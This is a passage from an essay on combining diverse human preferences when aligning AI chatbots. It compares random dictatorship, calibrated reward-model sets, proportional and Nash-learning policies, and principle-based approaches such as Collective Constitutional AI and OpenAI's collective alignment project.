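Limits on harm create subtler incentives. Rosa would gain by understating how much she likes the short replies she already gets. If she said that she loses only 2.5 units from long replies instead of 3, the short replies would seem to compensate her less, and the model would have to reduce warm replies to 75% to keep her at her floor.

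A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. The simplest example is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random each time and does what that person says they want. Lying can't help you, because your answer matters only when you are picked, and then a lie could get you something you don't want. One trained model can reproduce the lottery's average effects. Majority voting on every question is also strategyproof if each question has two possible answers. Both methods ignore how strongly people feel, which makes exaggeration useless but also prevents the methods from following Harsanyi's standard.

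Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss from random dictatorship on their data about kidneys, donated food and self-driving cars (labelled "trolley problems" in the table), and on raters' comparisons of chatbot responses. The majority margin is the average gap between the percentages of people on each side of a question. The last column shows how often a person's fitted preferences correctly predicted choices left out of the fitting.

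| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost compared with the best average | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Model responses | 60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss from random dictatorship grows as people become more divided. Wojtowicz and colleagues call it limited, which is fair for the kidney data but understates the loss in the trolley problems, where it reaches two fifths. The trolley figure is also the least reliable, because the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The food data came from only 19 people. Besides encouraging honest answers, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than either pooling or maximising the average when people chose consistently.

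How much exaggeration matters in practice depends on who the raters are. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to manipulate a chatbot they may never use, but an advocacy group invited to represent its members has much more reason to.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also choose not to reduce the votes to one ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, developed by several of the survey's authors, that fits a small set of reward models, each with its own weight. The set is calibrated if the total weight of the models that score A above B matches the share of people who prefer A to B. Two reward models would be enough for the five-person colour vote, one with a weight of 40% that ranks red, green, blue and one with a weight of 60% that ranks blue, red, green. The method doesn't require identifying raters or dividing them into groups.

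The developer could then have a chatbot draw one reward model's policy from the set at random for each conversation, show users several answers, write a statement of the common ground between them, or let users choose the policy that suits them.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that the reward models correspond to real people. The population where everyone ranks green in the middle and the one where everyone ranks blue in the middle produce identical votes on every pair, so a set of reward models that fits one also fits the other. The set could therefore include models of people who love green even when green is nobody's favourite in the actual population.

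*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses pairwise votes to limit what the population could look like, since they can't recover everyone's full ranking. The share of people whose favourite is red can't exceed red's share of the vote against any other colour. In the five-person vote, this caps red at 40%, blue at 60% and green at zero. The caps add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. In the two populations that split evenly on every pair, each colour's cap is 50%, and the votes don't determine the true shares.

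A policy that followed these caps in the cycle of 100 voters would answer red 30% of the time, blue 40% and green 30%, matching people's first choices. Nash learning gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The proportional policy is impartial in that it gives each person's first choice equal weight, while Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head comparison.

Proportionality suits questions of taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme, but it is a poor rule when one side's preferred answer would seriously harm others. If 5% of people wanted a chatbot to explain how to poison a neighbour, nobody would think it fair for the chatbot to do so in one conversation out of twenty. Proportionality doesn't follow Harsanyi either, since the lottery is again over who decides.

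### Agreeing on principles first

Developers could ask people to agree on principles and train a model to follow them, instead of combining judgments of particular responses. The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed something like this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that people with different moral beliefs need only find principles they can all accept as fair, without settling which moral theory is true. One way to find them is to ask what principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance. The tree-harvest experiments tested a small version of this.

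Contractualists, who hold that principles must be justifiable to everyone they affect, have made related proposals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that the people affected by a system agree on norms for its particular role. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that principles should come from a fair process, because a developer's own list, such as "helpful, honest and harmless", doesn't by itself justify a system's conduct to the people it affects.

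The college-admissions assistant shows how this could help. The students might agree that the assistant should briefly mention any aid a user could be eligible for. Poorer students would get the information they need, and well-off students would lose only a few seconds. Nobody would have to measure utilities or win a vote. But the principle is imprecise. People who accept it can still disagree about what "briefly" means, and whoever trains the model has to interpret it.

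Two companies have asked the public to propose principles or react to them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, described an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers built a constitution from statements that had support in both groups.

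About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

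Requiring support from both groups is a demanding kind of impartiality, since neither group can outvote the other. But it leaves out what they disagree about. The statements that failed this requirement included one that put individual liberty above collective welfare and another that gave priority to marginalised communities. These statements concern questions close to the ones that divided Harsanyi and Rawls, and a constitution that does not address those questions leaves the answers to the training process.

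In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries judged responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the company's existing rules for model behavior, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided whether to change the rules. It revised some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

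Neither exercise removes the need for aggregation. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views on principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

### Who chooses the method?

Given the same five colour votes, pooling picks red, Nash learning picks blue, and a proportional policy answers red 40% of the time. A developer who liked red could choose pooling and truthfully say that it counted every vote equally. Each method also has predictable beneficiaries. Nash learning favours majorities, average utility favours people with a lot at stake, and a floor favours whoever would otherwise fall below it. Critics can fairly object that choosing among these methods is itself partial.

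Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that setting weights and limits on harm would "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They reply that pooling already sets the weights, through decisions about whom to recruit, and already distributes harm among people. An explicit method at least lets others see those choices and contest them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit methods, but it doesn't make the choice of weights and limits impartial, and they leave open who should make it.

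Developers could also commit to a method for combining votes before seeing any of them. A developer who must apply one rule to many thousands of prompts can't easily choose it to favor a particular answer. But the developer can still foresee some of the rule's effects, such as that majority rule will disappoint small groups, and early commitment doesn't address those.

The most obvious remedy is to let the people affected choose the method, perhaps behind a veil of ignorance. But they would need a decision rule to make that choice, and then another to choose that rule. Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. This regress is less serious in practice. People often accept a voting system that wasn't their first choice because they helped to decide on it and can change it later. A developer could similarly let participants choose how to combine their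 judgments and reconsider that choice after seeing the results. In the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, however, the organisers chose the participants and the method of combining their views, and the companies decided which results to adopt.
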